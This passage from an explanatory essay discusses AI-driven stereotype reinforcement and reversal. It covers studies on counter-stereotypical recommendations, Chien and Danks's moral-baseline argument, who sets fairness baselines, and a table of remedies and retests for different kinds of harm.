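Kiritchenko and colleagues found that people over 35 who read counterfacts had lower implicit bias than those in the control group (p = 0.01), while younger women who read them had higher bias (p = 0.09). These results are worth following up, but they are weak evidence. The researchers treated p-values below 0.10 as significant, rather than the usual 0.05. They looked at men, women, older people, younger people and the four combinations of these. With two kinds of reply, this allows 16 comparisons with the control group, and one or two would be expected to pass the threshold by chance.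 It would therefore be premature to show counterfacts to older users and hide them from younger women.

#### Advice that reverses a stereotype

Counter-stereotypical advice has had a clearer effect on choices. *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction* (Allan, Azcona and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments with 782 people. Participants chose traits to describe strangers in photographs, first alone and then with recommendations that seemed to come from AI. Stereotypical recommendations strengthened participants' gender bias, and counter-stereotypical ones reversed it, leading participants to choose more typically male traits for women than for men.

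In the second experiment, participants' choices showed 46% as much bias as the stereotypical recommendations, but only 29% as much as the counter-stereotypical ones. Participants particularly resisted describing men with typically female traits. A developer probably wouldn't want to fully reverse the stereotypes anyway, since that replaces one bias with another.

Participants could see the recommendations while they chose, so the experiments do not show whether the effect lasted. According to *When Stereotypes GTG* (2024), earlier research found that counter-examples can affect implicit bias briefly, but lasting change is difficult. Anyone who uses counter-examples should therefore test people again after a delay.

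### Taking away an unfair benefit

A fix that helps one group can leave another worse off. Chien and Danks judge such losses against the moral baseline, so they think it is acceptable to stop a language model from portraying all computer scientists as white or Asian men, even if this discourages some men. In a just state of affairs, anyone with the right skills and knowledge could be a computer scientist, so men have no just claim to the extra encouragement. The portrayals are also inaccurate, since women, trans people and non-binary people work in the field.

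Chien and Danks say that moving towards the baseline may be permissible, not that it is always obligatory. Their argument also does not justify every loss. Suppose that 40% of both boys and girls would consider computing in a just world, but today 50% of boys and 25% of girls do. If new pictures change the figures to 44% and 33%, boys have lost only part of an unfair advantage. If the figures become 35% and 38%, boys have fallen below the baseline, and the argument no longer justifies their loss.

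The example also treats men as one group, although the original pictures leave out Black men. If the developer changed only the balance of genders, Black men would still be missing.

Chien and Danks describe two kinds of case in which a representational harm may be permissible. In the first, a more just state can't be reached without the harm, as may be true for the men in this example. In the second, other moral considerations outweigh the harm. Suppose a company's chatbot tends to use the wrong pronouns for people. This probably hurts trans users most, but forcing the company to change the outputs might restrict its freedom of expression. They do not endorse a simple calculation of harms and benefits.

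The pronoun example is less persuasive than the one about computer scientists. At most, it is a reason for the state not to force the company to act. The company could still have a duty to correct the pronouns, and doing so voluntarily would not violate its freedom.

### Who sets the baseline?

Nobody can observe the 40% in the computing example, because it depends on a judgement about what a just society would look like, and people disagree about this for political reasons. A company that chooses a baseline and adjusts its portrayals to move users towards it is trying to influence what millions of people believe, usually without asking them.

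A company's choice may conflict with US government policy. The July 2025 executive order tells federal agencies to buy language models that are truth-seeking and ideologically neutral, according to ETO AGORA's *Executive Order on Preventing Woke AI In The Federal Government* (2025). Developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgements into a model's outputs. Chien and Danks could accept the order's position that pictures of the Founding Fathers should be accurate, but it is much less clear what neutrality requires when a user asks for a picture of a computer scientist.

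A defender of the moral baseline can reply that the company cannot avoid influencing people, because the picture has to show somebody. Showing only men also affects beliefs, and so does matching the current workforce. Leaving the model as its training data made it is also a choice, and is no more neutral than the others.

This reply is more convincing for some responses than for others. Correcting a false impression, or showing a range of people when the user has left the question open, requires only modest assumptions about justice. Adding unrequested counter-narratives to change users' minds requires much stronger ones. The evidence that counter-narratives work is also weaker, so a company has less reason to take the risk.

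The company should therefore publish the baseline it uses and let users ask for something different. Engelmann and Susser's view that people must debate standards of equal standing in public also applies here, since a company's staff cannot settle such a question for everyone. If the company discounts a reported harm, it must have a reason other than who reported it.

### Responses and retests

The right response depends on what the measurement found. A retest should repeat the original measurement and check for damage caused by the remedy, such as the historical errors that followed Google's attempt to diversify its pictures. The last row of the table is the least certain, because none of the experiments above measured conflict between groups.

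| Pattern found | Response | Retest |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Output only: the system stereotypes, demeans or erases a group, but nobody has shown an effect on users | Retrain the model if the pattern appears across many outputs, or screen outputs if each one is recognisable. Suspend the feature if the harm is serious and neither works. | Repeat the original test and add a different task. Check accuracy and refusals. |
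| Felt harm: users report distress or lower self-esteem | Interview users to find the cause, then correct it. Offer support to those badly affected, and suspend the feature if the harm is severe. | Randomly assign users to the old or new version, unless the old one is too harmful to keep. Use the same scale straight after use and some weeks later, and report the affected group separately. |
| Changed belief: users think differently about a group | Remove the bias from the system first. Then consider varied answers, or warnings that give users something to check. Use counter-narratives only after a trial. | Randomly assign users to the old or new version. Ask about new examples after a delay, without the system on the screen. |
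| Conflict between groups: users become more hostile to another group or avoid it | Stop outputs that express or encourage contempt. Try counter-narratives on a small scale, with members of both groups involved. | Measure attitudes and behaviour in both groups, to check that one has not become more hostile as the other improves. |
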